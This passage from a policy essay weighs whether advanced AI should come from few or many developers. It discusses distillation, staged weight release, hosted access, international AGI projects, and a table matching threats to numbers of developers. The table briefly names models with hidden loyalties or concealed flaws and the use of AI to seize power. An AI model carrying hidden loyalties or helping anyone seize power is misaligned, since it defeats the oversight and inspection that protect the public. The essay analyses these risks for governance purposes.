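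A follower that copies its teacher imperfectly could inherit the teacher's blind spots but lose some of its safeguards, making it both more likely to cause trouble and less useful as a defender. Learning from several teachers may not help much, because *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) finds that leading models often give very similar answers even to open-ended questions.

### Between one developer and many

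Governments could allow only a few closed developers and supervise them closely, which would limit the number of weak links and keep some competition. Forethought suggests that a central body might have to approve the training of any significantly more capable model. But a government that decides who may build advanced AI has much of the power that the arrangement is supposed to disperse, and could favour companies that obey it. Courts, published rules and outside evaluators would make that harder. To limit any one company's lead, Forethought also proposes making the leader sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model. At the growth rate used earlier, those models would be about ten months old.

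Under staged release, a developer would keep a model closed while defenders use it to repair software, then publish its weights. Critics can object that the last stage is irreversible and that slow organisations will not be ready, whatever the schedule. The first developer to publish would also set the timetable for everyone, though a vote among developers before each release would reduce this unilateralist's curse. Staging makes most sense for abilities that defenders can counter within months, and little sense for help with biological weapons, where there may be no equivalent of a software update.

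A third possibility is to give people wide access to strong models without letting them download the weights, so that hosts can still limit misuse. But the hosts could also cut off critics or secretly change how the model behaves. Requiring several competing hosts and giving independent researchers access to the weights would reduce this danger. Forethought describes a version in which one project does only pretraining and safety testing, and many companies adapt its models and sell access. That would spread the benefits widely, but every product would share the same base model and probably many of its flaws.

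Governments could also build AGI together, as Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) discusses. Forethought has discussed a US-led coalition modelled on Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, which would treat AGI as commercial infrastructure. Shared voting rights could reassure members that no one country would control the AGI. But Forethought's *AGI and World Government* says the first successful project might become a de facto world government if AI then improved very quickly. It also says competitors might soon catch up instead, which is more likely if leads stay as short as they have been.

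### Which threats favour few developers?

| Threat | What matters most | Safer number |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemics | The least careful developer, and whether anyone publishes the weights | Few, all closed |
| Accidents with the most capable models | The least careful developer, unless others can contain the accident | Few |
| Ordinary hacking | How quickly typical organisations install fixes | Makes little difference once a capable model is public |
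| Hidden loyalties and other concealed flaws | The best independent inspector | Many, if their methods differ |
| Seizure of power | The leader's advantage over everyone else | Many |
| Shared errors in hiring or forecasting | How different the models are | Many that are not copies of each other |

The number of developers is only partly a matter of choice. Fogelson and colleagues expect abilities with a ceiling to spread to many developers, while only a few wealthy developers keep the rest. They note that regulating the abilities that spread may require cooperation from many developers, or controls built into the hardware.

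The way dangerous abilities are likely to spread is close to the opposite of what safety would require. The ability to design a pathogen most needs to stay in few hands, but it is likely to spread because a pathogen only has to be dangerous enough. The abilities that make it possible to seize power are the most likely to stay concentrated, which is a risk because seizing power depends on being far ahead of everyone else.
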